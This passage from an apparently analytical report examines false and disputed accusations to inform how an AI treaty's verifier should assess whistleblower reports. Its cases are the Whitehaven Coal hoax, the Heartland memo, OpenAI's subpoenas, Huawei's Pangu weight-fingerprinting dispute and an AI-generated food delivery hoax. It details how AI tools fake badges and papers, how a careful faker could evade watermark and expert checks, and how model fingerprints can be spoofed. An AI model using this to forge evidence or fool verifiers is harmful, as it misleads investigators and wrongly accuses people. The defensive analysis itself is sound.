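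How much a grudge should count against a report depends on how common grudges are among honest reporters. Suppose that one report in ten is false, that 60 per cent of fakers have a grudge against the employer, and that a third of honest reporters do, as in Beri and Baker's sample. Out of 1,000 reports, 60 of the 100 false ones and 300 of the 900 true ones would come from people with grudges. Learning of a grudge should then raise a verifier's estimate of the chance that the report is false from 10 per cent to about 17 per cent. That might justify another interview, but it is far from enough to reject the report. A third is also the minimum share for Beri and Baker's sample, because they could not tell whether the person had a grudge in nine of the 30 cases. If most of those nine did, a grudge would be almost no evidence that a report is false.

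Self-protection is a similar motive. Mechtenberg and colleagues quote someone who complained to *USA Today* about employees who report problems to protect themselves when their work is poor. The same person admitted that some of those reports had merit. An employee who expects to lose their job has a reason to invent a violation, but also to report a real one after years of silence.

A dismissal is harder to interpret because its meaning depends on the order of events. By the prosecutors' dates, Sharp's employment ended on about 1 April 2021, two days after the article. The FBI had searched his home a week before he left, and the company had grounds to dismiss him whatever he told the press. But his departure would have looked like retaliation to anyone who had heard only that an insider spoke out and then lost his job.

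Other employers could use the same argument dishonestly. Half the people in Beri and Baker's sample first reported the wrongdoing inside their own organisation, which gave the employer time to open a disciplinary file before any outsider heard about it. A verifier who finds that the file is older than the external report should therefore ask whether it is also older than the first internal complaint, and whether anyone outside the company can confirm its contents. For outside confirmation, Ubiquiti could have pointed to a search the FBI had carried out under a warrant.

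## Activists: the Whitehaven Coal hoax and the Heartland documents

Nickolas Sharp's story worked only while nobody knew he was the source. Jonathan Moylan, an Australian environmental activist, put his own phone number on a false press release in January 2013 and later said he had expected journalists to see through it.

### A press release from a tent

Moylan was camping in Leard State Forest in New South Wales, where he and other campaigners were trying to stop Whitehaven Coal from building an open-cut mine at Maules Creek. ANZ, one of Australia's largest banks, was lending A$1.2 billion for the project. On 7 January Moylan sent a press release under ANZ's logo saying the bank had withdrawn the loan on environmental and ethical grounds.

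New Matilda's *How the Whitehaven Coal Hoaxer Escaped Jail Time* (2014) describes a hoax that took little skill. Moylan copied the layout of ANZ's real releases, bought a web domain that looked like the bank's for less than A$30, and wrote to 295 people at 98 media organisations. He listed Toby Kent, ANZ's actual head of corporate sustainability, as the contact, recorded a voicemail greeting in Kent's name, and impersonated him when journalists rang. SBS's *Hoax media release activist walks free* reprints a fabricated quotation in which Kent promised that ANZ would not invest in coal projects that caused "significant dislocation of farmers".

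The first report appeared within ten minutes. A journalist at the news agency AAP left a message for Kent and published without waiting for a reply, and several large news sites carried the agency's story automatically. The Australian Financial Review's reporter couldn't reach a Whitehaven spokesperson and published anyway. The Business Spectator and Bloomberg then repeated the Review's version. A trader looking for confirmation would have found the story in several places, but it all came from one email. The false speech on Qatar's news agency similarly seemed to have several sources.

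Whitehaven's shares fell nearly 9 per cent in 23 minutes, from A$3.515 to A$3.21, cutting the company's market value by A$314 million. One call to ANZ was enough to expose the fake, but the Review's reporter called only after publishing, unlike more careful journalists. Trading stopped when the hoax came to light (New Matilda's *Moylan Avoids Jail Over Maules Creek Mine hoax* (2014)), and by the end of the day the price had recovered to A$3.50.

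Investors lost far less than A$314 million. The Guardian's *Jonathan Moylan* (2014) cites a report that put shareholders' losses at no more than A$450,360. Those who lost money had mainly sold during the fall, and whoever bought from them gained. Shareholders who did nothing that day ended up almost exactly where they had started. A short-lived false report of a treaty violation would probably do its damage in the same way, by leading someone to take an irreversible step before it was corrected.

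Moylan soon admitted responsibility. The market regulator, ASIC, searched his camp and took his phone and laptop, according to International Business Times' *Potential 10 year jail term 500000 fine Whitehaven Coal hoax press release*. Before sending the release he had looked up the criminal law on identity theft and false documents but overlooked the Corporations Act, under which spreading false information to the market carries up to ten years in prison. He pleaded guilty in May 2014. On 25 July Justice David Davies of the New South Wales Supreme Court sentenced him to 20 months' imprisonment and released him at once on a two-year good behaviour bond. A machine-written summary of the judgment, LEAP Legal Software's *R v Moylan*, lists among the reasons for leniency that he admitted the hoax quickly, pleaded guilty and made no money from it.

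### A hoax that needs a denial

Moylan's barrister told the court that his client had hoped journalists would look into the release, report it as a hoax and force ANZ to deny it publicly, which would confirm that the bank was still lending to the mine. Moylan had read about the Yes Men, activists who impersonate powerful people to draw attention to a cause. One of them had appeared on television as a spokesman for a chemical company responsible for a disaster.

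Moylan's method depended on crediting ANZ with a decision that his side would have applauded, because the bank could then correct him only by telling its customers something they might dislike. Denying a false accusation, by contrast, helps the target, because an innocent party that clears itself looks wronged. An activist who wanted to embarrass an AI company in Moylan's way would therefore be unlikely to report a made-up treaty violation. A fake announcement that the company had stopped training its most powerful model would work better, because the company would have to correct it by saying that it had not.

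The prosecution doubted that Moylan had expected the hoax to be exposed so quickly. He had spent four days preparing it, and the crown lawyer, David Staehli, argued that the web address and the voicemail showed he expected to deceive people. The voicemail is the best evidence, since a journalist who rang the number to check the story would have reached the hoaxer. Moylan had also visited Whitehaven's page on the stock exchange's website 14 times in the months before, which a campaigner might also do to follow the company. But a fellow activist told ASIC that Moylan was surprised when the media reported the release as true.

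According to Green Left's *Coal prank activist Jono Moylan avoids jail*, Davies accepted that Moylan had not meant to hurt investors and had believed the hoax would be uncovered quickly. But Davies found it "quite hypocritical" of Moylan to blame journalists for running a story he had designed for some of them to run. Both findings can be right, because ANZ would have had nothing to deny if nobody had believed the release even briefly.

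A hoaxer who plans to be found out can be careless in ways that a serious forger cannot. Moylan could leave a working phone number and use a newly bought domain because he wanted somebody to notice. He also had to own up, or at least not mind being caught, because ANZ could otherwise have blamed an anonymous criminal and said no more about the mine. A forger whose fake has to last must stay hidden for as long as people are acting on it, and needs an account of the document's origin that holds up to questioning. Whoever forged the Zinoviev letter hid well enough that a century of research has produced only a prime suspect.

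A hoaxer's good intentions do little to protect the people deceived before the hoax is revealed. Staehli spoke of a "loss of control" once the release had gone to hundreds of people. If someone planted a false violation report to make a point and confessed the next day, the accused government might already have received a formal notice and have a few days left to answer it. A suspicious government might also doubt the confession, because the person had just lied and could have been forced to confess.

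A confidential channel would not attract most hoaxers of this kind, because the public would not see the hoax. The exception is someone who wants to show that the people running the channel are easily fooled. In 1996 the physicist Alan Sokal got a cultural studies journal to publish an article of deliberate nonsense and then announced what he had done. A critic of an AI treaty could similarly send its verifier a report from an invented technician and publish the reply.

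### The Heartland documents

In 2012 Peter Gleick, another activist of sorts, used a false name to get documents from the Heartland Institute, a free-market think tank in Chicago that promotes doubts about global warming. Gleick was a hydrologist and the president of the Pacific Institute, an environmental research organisation in California. The documents were mostly genuine.

Salon's *Climate scientist admits swiping documents* (2012) quotes Gleick's account at length. Early in 2012, he said, an anonymous sender posted him a document that seemed to describe Heartland's climate strategy and mentioned him by name. To check it, he wrote to Heartland "under someone else's name" and asked for more. Staff took him for a board member and emailed him papers from the board's January meeting, including the budget and a fundraising plan. He then sent everything anonymously to journalists and climate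 commentators, using the name "Heartland Insider" according to Climate Audit (2012), a blog that often criticises climate scientists. He was not an insider, so anyone who accepted the papers because of that name was deceived about where they came from.

The documents appeared online on 14 February. They showed payments to well-known climate sceptics and plans to influence how schools teach climate science. The Associated Press confirmed much of the information through other sources (Hunt, 2012, *Peter Gleick reveals himself as source of Heartland documents*). The next day the Heartland Institute said that some documents were stolen and some "may have been altered". It called one, a two-page memo headed "Confidential Memo: 2012 Heartland Climate Strategy", "a total fake". Gleick confessed to the deception on 20 February, after bloggers had begun to name him. He denied writing the memo or changing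 any of the documents.

Heartland's president, Joseph Bast, called this denial unbelievable. Sceptics pointed to the memo's style, including its use of parentheses, and to hidden data in the files that placed the leaker on the west coast of the United States, where Gleick lived. The location proves little, because if the memo did come to him on paper, he would have had to scan it on the same coast. The content is a better clue. The memo repeats facts in the board papers, so its author had either seen those papers or worked with people who had. If Gleick had the memo before he tricked Heartland, somebody close to Heartland probably wrote it. If it dates from afterwards, he could have written it himself. A postmarked envelope would have been good evidence for his version.

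Heartland hired Protek, a forensics firm, to search its computers and published the result in May. Protek concluded that the memo had not been created on Heartland's system and had never been there before 14 February. Green Review's *New Evidence Released in Fakegate Global Warming Scandal* (2012) reprints the press release, which also cites Juola & Associates, specialists in identifying authors from their writing. They thought it "more likely than not" that Gleick had written or compiled the memo.

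Angliss (2012), in *Digital forensic investigation fails to show that Heartland did not author climate*, found gaps in Protek's work. The firm looked at only one of Heartland's several offices and may not have examined every relevant device. It mainly interviewed employees who had emailed papers to the impostor, although Gleick said that the memo had come by post. The memo includes a request that only some of the directors and senior staff see it, so a director could honestly have said it was unfamiliar even if it was real.

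DeSmog's *Evaluation shows "Faked" Heartland Climate Strategy Memo is Authentic* (2012) goes further and argues that the memo's authors would have had a reason to disown it, because admitting to it would reveal that they had kept it from the rest of the board. That would give Heartland a motive to lie, but it isn't evidence that Heartland did. DeSmog had also been the first to publish the leak, so it had an interest in the memo being authentic.

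The Pacific Institute hired outside counsel to review Gleick's actions, and reinstated him in June after about three months' leave. Its board said that the review "has supported what Dr. Gleick has stated publicly" and that it did not condone what he did (Pacific Institute (2012)). Goldenberg (2012), in *Peter Gleick Reinstated by Pacific Institute*, reported that the institute offered no further information, so outsiders could not judge how the reviewers had tested his denial. Bast called the review "a whitewash" and said that Heartland had asked the federal government to prosecute (Los Angeles Times' *Peter Gleick reinstated after investigation into Heartland papers* (2012)). The evidence gives some reason to doubt that Heartland wrote the memo, but nobody has shown that Gleick did.

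One doubtful document among several was enough to draw attention away from the rest. The journalist Keith Kloor wrote in Discover's *Tales From the Heartland* that he had left the memo out of his first post because "something smelled fishy about it". Most of what the leak revealed was in the board papers and did not depend on the memo. But Heartland could deny the memo, and this allowed it to speak of "stolen and fake documents" as though they were all alike.

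### What groups and individuals have to lose

A campaign group needs people to keep believing its reports, and a single forgery can discredit years of accurate work. Gleick's deception also harmed other people. Michael McPhaden, who led the American Geophysical Union, called the affair "a tragedy on so many levels" (KCUR (2012)). Gleick resigned as chair of the union's task force on scientific ethics, as Physics Today's *Climate document leak leads to scientist’s resignation* (2012) reported the next day. The New York Times columnist Andrew Revkin said that Gleick's actions threatened to undercut his own cause.

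A court can also pursue a group's bank accounts, employees and directors. Heartland threatened legal action against people who had only published the documents. An organisation with a lawyer would probably have learned about the Corporations Act before sending out a release like Moylan's. Few campaign groups could afford to hire a consulting firm to act for them, as Meta did.

Someone who acts alone escapes most of these restraints. Moylan lived in a tent and had little that a court could take. About 100 supporters came to his hearing, and a former leader of the Australian Greens gave him a character reference. The judge said that, of the offences Moylan had committed for his beliefs, the hoax "was the most successful" in drawing public attention. Gleick had far more to lose, but he deceived Heartland anyway, out of what he called frustration with its attacks on climate science. Heartland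 lost donors after activists pressured the companies named in its papers.

Both men faced consequences, but someone who believes that superintelligence could kill everyone might consider them minor. Such a person might well accept a suspended sentence to get a laboratory inspected, and might tell themselves that the violation they had invented would soon happen anyway. They would normally want the treaty to work, but their fake, once exposed, would damage the treaty because the accused state could point to it each time somebody made a new accusation.

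### OpenAI's subpoenas

An organisation under attack can also discredit its critics by claiming that somebody is paying them. In 2025 OpenAI served subpoenas for documents on at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025). The subpoenas were part of a lawsuit between OpenAI and Elon Musk, a co-founder who now ran a competitor and was trying to stop OpenAI from becoming a for-profit company.

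One of the groups was Encode, which campaigned for SB 53, a California bill on the safety of advanced AI that also protects whistleblowers. Encode had filed a brief in the lawsuit that supported some of Musk's arguments. A sheriff's deputy came to the home of Nathan Calvin, who worked for Encode, as he and his wife sat down to dinner. According to an account quoted in *OpenAI #15*, by the blogger thezvi, OpenAI wanted any documents about Musk's part in founding Encode, and any communications with him and with Mark Zuckerberg of Meta. Musk had reportedly tried to bring Zuckerberg into a bid for OpenAI. Calvin answered that no such documents existed.

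Another was the Midas Project, which had published *The OpenAI Files*, a 50-page report on the company's history. *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (Field, 2025) reports that Tyler Johnston, the project's founder and only employee, learned from his roommate on 19 August that a man was at the door with legal papers.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the company was preserving evidence for the Musk case and looking for conflicts of interest or links to competitors. He also said that sending a deputy was standard procedure and that OpenAI had not opposed SB 53, only submitted comments on it (The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*). Ann O'Leary, a lawyer for OpenAI, said more bluntly that the groups kept avoiding the question of "who is really funding them" (The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by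 competitors worth billions*). The groups called the subpoenas overly broad and a form of intimidation. Calvin said OpenAI seemed unable to believe that Encode consisted of people who "actually care about this".

OpenAI had some grounds for suspicion. Companies do pay others to attack their competitors, Musk had an interest in slowing OpenAI down, and Encode had chosen to take part in his lawsuit. A judge deciding how much weight to give a brief may fairly want to know who paid for it. But answering a subpoena takes money and time, which is a much heavier burden for a group with one employee than for OpenAI.

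SB 53 became law despite the quarrel, and Calvin went public with his experience afterwards. OpenAI continued to accuse Musk himself. On 6 April 2026, weeks before OpenAI and Musk were due to go to trial, Kwon asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to investigate Musk for "improper and anti-competitive behavior" (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Calls for Investigation Into Musk by California, Delaware* (2026)).

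Who funded an accusation matters most when readers have to take the accuser's word, and much less for a report like *The OpenAI Files*, because anyone can compare its dates and quotations with the originals. Proof that Musk had funded the group would mainly be a reason to look for what it had left out.

The suspicion is hard to remove, because a group with no secret funder has no documents to produce. Calvin answered that the documents did not exist, but a group hiding a funder would say the same. Even without evidence, O'Leary's question might lead a listener to discount the next thing Encode said about OpenAI.

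Under an AI treaty, the accused government could do the same by claiming that a foreign company or intelligence service was paying the informant. A real technician could rebut this only by revealing who they were, what they earned and whom they had been talking to, which would let the government find and arrest them. If the technician stayed silent and the verifier rejected the report for that reason, the government would have escaped a true accusation without having to answer it.

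## Two anonymous accounts, 2025 and 2026: Huawei's model and a food delivery company

OpenAI knew who its critics were and wanted to know who was paying them. In July 2025 and January 2026, by contrast, anonymous people accused companies of misconduct. The first accusation, against the Chinese technology company Huawei, is still in dispute. The second, against a food delivery company, was a hoax. Anyone who checked the accusations didn't know what the accusers hoped to gain.

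### A resemblance between two models

On 30 June 2025 Huawei released Pangu Pro MoE, a language model that anyone could download, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*. Huawei said it had trained the model on its own Ascend chips, so the release also advertised a Chinese alternative to Nvidia. On 4 July a group calling itself HonestAGI posted a paper about the model on GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

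Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, argued that Huawei had not trained its model from scratch but had "upcycled" Qwen-2.5 14B, a smaller model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Upcycling means building a larger model out of a trained one and then training it further. The paper lists six names with no university or employer, only an Outlook email address. Zhang (2025) reported on the business site TMTPost that the author claimed to be a Korean student at the University of Costa Rica. The group declared no outside funding or competing interests, but readers could not check this without knowing who its members were.

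Yoon and colleagues compared language models by their weights, the billions of numbers that make up a model. The weights sit in a stack of layers, and each layer has four tables of them (query, key, value and output) that control how the model relates the words of a text to each other. The group calculated the standard deviation of each table, which measures how widely its numbers are spread, so a model with 40 layers yields four lists of 40 figures. They rescaled each list to an average of zero and a variance of one, so that only the shape of the curve mattered, and correlated it with the matching list from another model. If one model had fewer layers, they stretched its list to the same length. A correlation of 1 means that the two curves have exactly the same shape.

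Pangu and Qwen scored 0.867, 0.928, 0.939 and 0.973 on the four tables, an average of 0.927. Most other pairs among the twelve models the group compared scored between 0.3 and 0.7, and models within the Qwen family scored between 0.4 and 0.9. The group also tried the method on models with a known parent. One was a mixture of experts, a model that uses only some of its parts for each input, which its developers had openly upcycled from an older Qwen model. It had kept its parent's curves. This is the most relevant evidence in the paper, because Huawei's accusers suspected that Pangu Pro MoE, also a mixture of experts, was made the same way.

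Other parts of the paper are less convincing. Yoon and colleagues wrote that the model's main contributors were "probably aware of their misconduct", which no statistic about weights could show. They also gave Pangu's training length as 13 trillion tokens (pieces of text) in one place and 15 trillion in another.

Huawei denied the accusation on 5 July. Its research division, Noah's Ark Lab, said the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models", according to Reuters' *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025). The accusers had also pointed to a line in Huawei's published code that read "Copyright 2024 The Qwen team, Alibaba Group". Huawei replied that some of its code followed common open-source practice and that it had labelled all such components properly, according to The Decoder's *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism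 claims*. This explains the copyright line well, since a company can borrow the code that runs a model and still train the weights itself, but it does not explain why the weights are so similar. By then HonestAGI's analysis had disappeared from GitHub, though a web archive kept a copy.

### How much a fingerprint proves

Anyone can download the two models and check the figure of 0.927 without trusting HonestAGI. But HonestAGI chose the measure, and someone who wanted to find a match could try ten measures and publish only the most alarming result. The best protection is for other people to try the measure on models that the accuser did not choose.

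Zhang and Goldstein (2025), in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, tested HonestAGI's measure on a benchmark of models of known origin. It classified 99.6 per cent of the pairs correctly. At a setting that wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the unrelated pairs, it caught 99.2 per cent of the related ones. This supports the accusers, but an investigator who compared a new model with 100 unrelated ones at that setting would expect about one false match. Zhang and Goldstein also point out that the measure gives only a similarity score, whereas their own method calculates how likely a resemblance is to arise by chance.

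*Who Built This Model?* (Chen, Shang and Liu, 2026) is more critical. It compared more than 110 pairs of models and found that the measure reliably gave high scores to models with a common parent. But the measure had trouble telling unrelated models from models of different sizes in one company's series, because the two groups' scores overlapped substantially, even around 0.92. The paper rescaled its scores, so its 0.92 may not correspond exactly to HonestAGI's, but the overlap still suggests that a high score can have causes other than copying. For example, weights may tend to spread out in a similar way from the first layer to the last in many models, which would make unrelated curves look alike.

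Both teams were promoting methods of their own and had some reason to find fault with an older one. On a reasonable reading of their results, the resemblance was good evidence, though not proof, that Huawei had copied Qwen, and it deserved a detailed answer from the company.

An accuser could also fake a resemblance between models. *SELF* (2025) shows this with HuRef, another fingerprinting method, which feeds text into the models it compares. Carefully chosen text made a Qwen model look closely related to Llama 2, an unrelated model from Meta. HonestAGI's measure uses only the weights, so this trick would not work on it. But a verifier who accepted a technical test from an unknown accuser would have to check the test as well as the result.

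Huawei could answer much better than it did. Developers usually save copies of a model at intervals during training. If Huawei trained Pangu from scratch, the earliest copies would be close to random numbers, and if it started from Qwen, they would look like Qwen. Huawei could show these copies to an independent expert without publishing them.

### The author inside the lab

By 6 July a second anonymous accusation was circulating, titled *盘古之殇*, or roughly "The Tragedy of Pangu" (hw-whistleblower, 2025). The author claims to work on the Pangu team at Noah's Ark Lab and begins by listing details to prove it. These include the names of the lab's current and former directors and the military-sounding names of internal units, such as the "Fourth Column", which built the basic language models. The author also says that staff from other cities had to spend weeks at Huawei's research centre in Suzhou,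 where they lived in hotels and worked on Saturdays, with afternoon tea and, once, crayfish.

*INSIDE AI #16* (2025), a newsletter from the AI Whistleblower Initiative, which supports insiders at AI companies, summarizes the main allegations in English. According to the account, a team called the Small Model Lab repeatedly took the weights of competitors' models, first Qwen 2.5 and then DeepSeek-V3, and presented the results as its own work. Meanwhile, the Fourth Column struggled to train its models from scratch on Ascend chips, with less freedom and fewer resources. The account's author had heard from colleagues that the Small Model Lab tried to "wash away the Qwen watermark", partly by deliberately training the model on bad data.

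The crayfish detail is useful because an outsider would be unlikely to invent it and former employees could confirm it. The author says many of the lab's experts had left, so a journalist could have asked some of them without alerting Huawei. But their answers would have shown only that the author knew the workplace. A lab employee could describe the hotels accurately and still be wrong about the weights. The most damaging claim, that the team had concealed what it did, was hearsay by the author's own account.

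The essay also adds less to HonestAGI's paper than it seems to. The paper was already public, so the author could have taken the claim about Qwen from it. The claim about DeepSeek was new, which makes it more useful to an investigator. According to the author, the Small Model Lab used DeepSeek's weights to get a model with 718 billion parameters (weights) running. Huawei released a model of that size the same month, so outsiders could have compared it with DeepSeek-V3. But the author also said that the Fourth Column had trained a model of exactly that size from scratch. If the released model showed no sign of DeepSeek's weights, it might be the Fourth Column's, so the result wouldn't disprove the claim about the Small Model Lab.

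The author may have resented a team that got more resources and credit, but an honest employee would also be angry if the team had got them by cheating.

The essay centred on Wang Yunhe, who had run the Small Model Lab and became director of Noah's Ark Lab in 2025. He confirmed his resignation on 28 March 2026, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei Ex-Staff Draw Capital as AI Agent Startup Secures Angel Funding*, and started a company with another researcher from the lab. The Chinese outlet LatePost interviewed him that August, in an article republished by 网易 as *对谈华为前大模型负责人王云鹤* (2026). LatePost reported that the dispute had made it harder for him to raise money, but that his investors had looked into it and thought he had done nothing wrong. These investors are hardly neutral, though they had good reason to check carefully before investing.

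Wang told LatePost that when he took over, he proposed turning a mature "dense" model, one that uses all of its parts for every input, into a mixture of experts. He said his colleagues could not agree on the idea. His accusers had described the same technique, but Wang didn't name the dense model he had in mind. Huawei had dense models of its own, including one with 135 billion parameters that the anonymous author says the Fourth Column trained from scratch, and converting one of those would not have deceived anyone.

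The accusation is still neither proved nor disproved. DIGITIMES's *Huawei's PanguLM comeback hinges on Richard Yu after credibility hit* (2026) shows that the Taiwanese trade press still regarded Pangu's reputation as damaged in June. In September, Huawei published the training code for a later model, openPangu-2.0 (TechNode's *Huawei open-sources openPangu-2.0 pretraining, SFT and RL code* (2026)). The code shows how Huawei trains models now, but not where the weights of the 2025 model came from.

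### A confession on Reddit

On 2 January 2026 someone with a new Reddit account, Trowaway_whistleblow, claimed to be a software engineer about to leave a large food delivery company, which the poster did not name. The post alleged that the company slowed down ordinary deliveries so that priority orders would look faster, and that it charged a "regulatory response fee" to pay for lobbying against drivers' unions. The post also alleged that the company gave each driver a "desperation score". Drivers who immediately accepted badly paid orders late at night supposedly got a high score, and the system then stopped offering them better-paid ones.

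The post received about 86,000 upvotes, and a screenshot of it got more than 36 million views on X. The post was plausible because DoorDash had taken drivers' tips and Uber had used a secret tool to avoid regulators. In *AI-generated Reddit post shows challenges in detecting fact from fiction*, Jones (2026) reported for the news site Semafor that some news outlets gave the allegations credibility before journalists exposed them.

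In Platformer's *Debunking the AI food delivery hoax that fooled Reddit*, the American technology journalist Casey Newton describes messaging the poster through Reddit and giving his number on Signal, an encrypted messaging service. The poster wrote to him there nine minutes later. They said that other news organisations had asked for more personal information than was safe to give, and made spelling mistakes that had not appeared in the original post.

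Newton said he would try to protect the poster's anonymity but needed to verify their identity. The poster offered an employee badge with the name blurred and sent a photograph of one from Uber Eats. Newton thought it looked plausible and asked for anything else that might support the allegations. The poster said they were afraid of getting caught, but then agreed to look.

The next morning Newton received an 18-page technical paper, "AllocNet-T: High-Dimensional Temporal Supply State Modeling". It appeared to come from a "Behavioral Economics Division" at Uber, was dated 14 October 2024, and was marked "Confidential" on every page. Most of it described the AI system behind the desperation score, with charts, diagrams and formulas. Newton had read many AI papers that looked like this, and he lacked the technical knowledge to see that the content was nonsense. He admits that it fooled him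 at first.

He then noticed that the paper backed up every allegation in the Reddit post, including those that had nothing to do with the score. Although the paper was about the design of a software system, it had a long section on how to evade regulators. It also proposed using Apple Watch data to find drivers in distress, and listening through their phones for crying and arguments. A real engineer would have had no reason to put all this in one document, but someone faking evidence for the Reddit post would.

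The poster meanwhile pressured Newton by saying other reporters also had the paper, and asked when he would publish. When Newton asked for a current or former colleague who could help him understand it, the poster replied, "Not really."

By now Newton was suspicious of the badge. Google's image tools add an invisible watermark called SynthID to the pictures they make, and Google's Gemini model can detect it. Newton uploaded the badge to Gemini and got the answer that Google AI had edited or generated "most or all of this image". He told the poster that he would need a name and a LinkedIn profile before they went any further. The poster answered "Thats ok. Bye" and deleted the Signal account a few hours later.

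Newton also showed the paper to a former engineer at a ride-sharing company, who found mistakes in it. The engineer said that companies run experiments and report the results in narrow documents, and that they do not write down sinister plans to exploit workers and evade regulators. Uber Eats and DoorDash both denied that the post was about them or that they did what it described, though they would have had reason to deny it even if it were true.

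Exposing the fake did not reveal why someone had made it. Alexios Mantzarlis, who co-writes a newsletter on digital deception, told Newton he had no idea why but assumed it was a prank. Alex Schultz of the publication Hard Reset, who had also exchanged messages with the poster, was sure the aim was to defame Uber Eats by getting a reporter to publish a libellous story, according to Pixel Envy's *A Viral Reddit Post About Food Delivery Apps Was an A.I. Scam*. The poster did send the paper to several journalists, which fits Schultz's theory, but a prankster, a competitor or a trader betting against Uber's shares might have done the same.

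Newton did not need to know the motive to decide against publishing, but it would have helped him judge what to expect next. A prankster would probably stop after being caught, whereas someone working for a competitor might return with a better document. Mantzarlis also mentioned Russian operations that send reporters false leads to waste their time. If that was the purpose, the hoax partly worked, because Newton spent his weekend on it.

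### Checks against a better faker

Newton wrote that he would once have trusted such a paper largely because it would have taken so long to make. AI tools can now produce one in minutes and a badge in seconds. The sender made several avoidable mistakes, and a more careful faker could get past some of Newton's checks.

The watermark check works only on images from tools that add a watermark the verifier can read. A faker could use another tool, or print a badge and photograph it, and Gemini would find nothing. A clean result is therefore almost no evidence that an image is real. A positive result is much better evidence of a fake, but it can have an innocent explanation. Newton had agreed to accept a badge with the name blurred, and a real employee might have asked Gemini to do the blurring, so he was right to ask another question before drawing a conclusion.

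Signs of AI in the writing are even weaker evidence. A frightened employee might use a chatbot to disguise their style or correct their English, then make mistakes when typing quick messages. That would produce the same difference Newton noticed between the post and the chat.

The former engineer judged the paper without relying on a watermark, but that approach works only if the faker doesn't know the company. Someone who had worked at Uber would know how its engineers write and could ask an AI model for a short, dull report on a single experiment. Such a report would also look less suspiciously complete than the 18-page paper. The engineer's general rule has exceptions too, because people sometimes put discreditable plans in writing, as the consultants whom Meta paid to attack TikTok did in their emails.

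Asking the same person for more documents would not help much, because all the documents would still come from one source. A faker with a good AI model could quickly supply earlier drafts, meeting notes and a spreadsheet, all consistent with each other.

Checking a name and an employment record would expose an outsider, whatever tools the outsider had used. But many honest employees would refuse to give them, or to name a colleague, and a colleague suggested by the poster could have been an accomplice. It is better for the verifier to choose the witnesses, as Newton did when he went to an engineer he already knew. He could also have asked several former Uber employees whether the division named on the title page had ever existed.

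These checks all concern the person or the paperwork, so a faker with real access, like Nickolas Sharp at Ubiquiti, might pass every one. The verifier would then have to test the allegation itself. If the desperation score existed, it would affect drivers in ways they could observe. Fifty drivers could accept every bad order for a month while 50 others in the same city refused them. If the allegation was true, the first group should afterwards see fewer well-paid offers at the same times and places. The experiment would be slow, and something else could cause a difference, but a forged document could not affect the result.

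### Something outsiders can test

HonestAGI could accuse Huawei anonymously and still be taken seriously because the accusation concerned files that anyone could download, so researchers could examine its method without knowing who was behind it. The Reddit poster made claims about software on a food delivery company's own servers, so readers had only the poster's word and, later, the fake documents.

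Even so, the released model did not settle the Huawei dispute. Both sides could examine the same weights, but they disagreed about whether training had begun with random numbers or with Qwen. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues limits the number of operations used in training, which is also part of a model's history and is not recorded in its weights. An investigator might estimate the number from the model's size and abilities, but only roughly.

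A company hiding a training run would not release the model. The closest equivalent to the Pangu files would be an employee smuggling out a copy of the weights, at great personal risk. A copy would be far harder to fake than an 18-page paper, because the model has to work. The easiest way to fake one would be to train a public model a little more and present it as the product of a secret project. Fingerprinting would help expose this, since Zhang and Goldstein designed their method to recognise a model's parent even after upcycling or long further training. If the stolen model matched no public one, the verifier would know that somebody had trained something new, but not who or where.

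An employee who could not copy the weights might be able to let the verifier question the model. Zhang and Goldstein warn that such tests depend heavily on the questions asked, and that unrelated models often give nearly identical answers. The answers might show that the company had a more capable model than it admitted, but they would be poor evidence of where the model came from.

Most informants would have something much less substantial, such as a photograph of a server hall, a log file or a chart of the training run's progress. An AI tool can make any of these as easily as it made the badge. They become useful when the verifier can check them against something the informant doesn't control. The serial number on a photographed chip, for example, should match the manufacturer's record of a sale. If the informant gives an address, the verifier can ask the electricity company how much power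 the building uses. A faker would need to know real serial numbers or choose a building with a suspiciously large power supply, which someone at a chip distributor or a competitor might manage.

An honest technician might have none of these things. The Pangu author, if genuine, had only heard from colleagues that the other team was disguising its model, so would have had nothing to hand over on that point, even to a verifier who promised complete secrecy.

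## What the cases share, and what treaty rules could do

A verifier has to decide whether to act on a report before knowing if it is true. Earlier fakes give some idea of how long that uncertainty can last and what can go wrong in the meantime.

### Nine false reports compared

The table lists nine reports that were false, or almost certainly were. An asterisk marks a motive that rests on a single case.

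| Case | Motive | Form | Timing | What exposed it | Time to exposure | Harm done by then? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zinoviev letter, 1924 | To wreck a treaty | Forged order, seen only in translation | Shortly before ratification was due | Historians' work in secret files | About 75 years | Yes: Britain gave up the treaties within a month |
| Lavizan-3, 2015 | To wreck a deal | Unnamed insiders, quoted by exiles | Five weeks before a deadline | Satellite images, a door-maker's website, a visitor's GPS records | First flaw in about 30 hours | No: the talks went on |
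| Qatar, 2017 | To isolate a rival state* | False speech on an official website | Days after a summit | Guests and film of the ceremony | Days | No, but four states broke off relations 12 days after the fake |
| Yili, 2010 | To hurt a competitor* | Invented parents on web forums | No fixed date | Police investigation | About three months | Yes: 2.6 million clicks |
| Renault, 2010–11 | Payment from the recipient* | Invented bank accounts from a secret source | After an anonymous letter had named suspects | Swiss and Liechtenstein authorities | Seven months | Yes: three dismissals |
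| Papa Johns, 2025 | Profit from share prices* (suspected) | False news story | An hour before markets opened | A source close to the company | Same day | Yes, for people who bought at the peak |
| Ubiquiti, 2021 | To escape blame* | Real employee's testimony to a journalist | Six days after an FBI search | Payment and internet records | Eight months | Yes: $4 billion off the company's value |
| Whitehaven, 2013 | To publicise a cause* | Fake press release | While the market was open | A call to the bank | Same day | Partly: the price recovered, but some sellers lost money |
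| Food delivery, 2026 | Unknown* | Anonymous confession, fake badge and paper | No evident reason for the date | An image watermark and a former engineer | Days | Partly: 36 million views of a screenshot |

Only sabotage of an agreement has two cases behind it, and in one of them nobody has shown that the exiles knew their claim about Lavizan-3 was false. One case is too few to show that sellers of information usually forge bank records or that frightened employees usually go to journalists. The table also leaves out unresolved accusations, such as those about Huawei's model and DeepSeek's chips. It can include only fakes that somebody caught, so the average fake probably lasts longer than these did.

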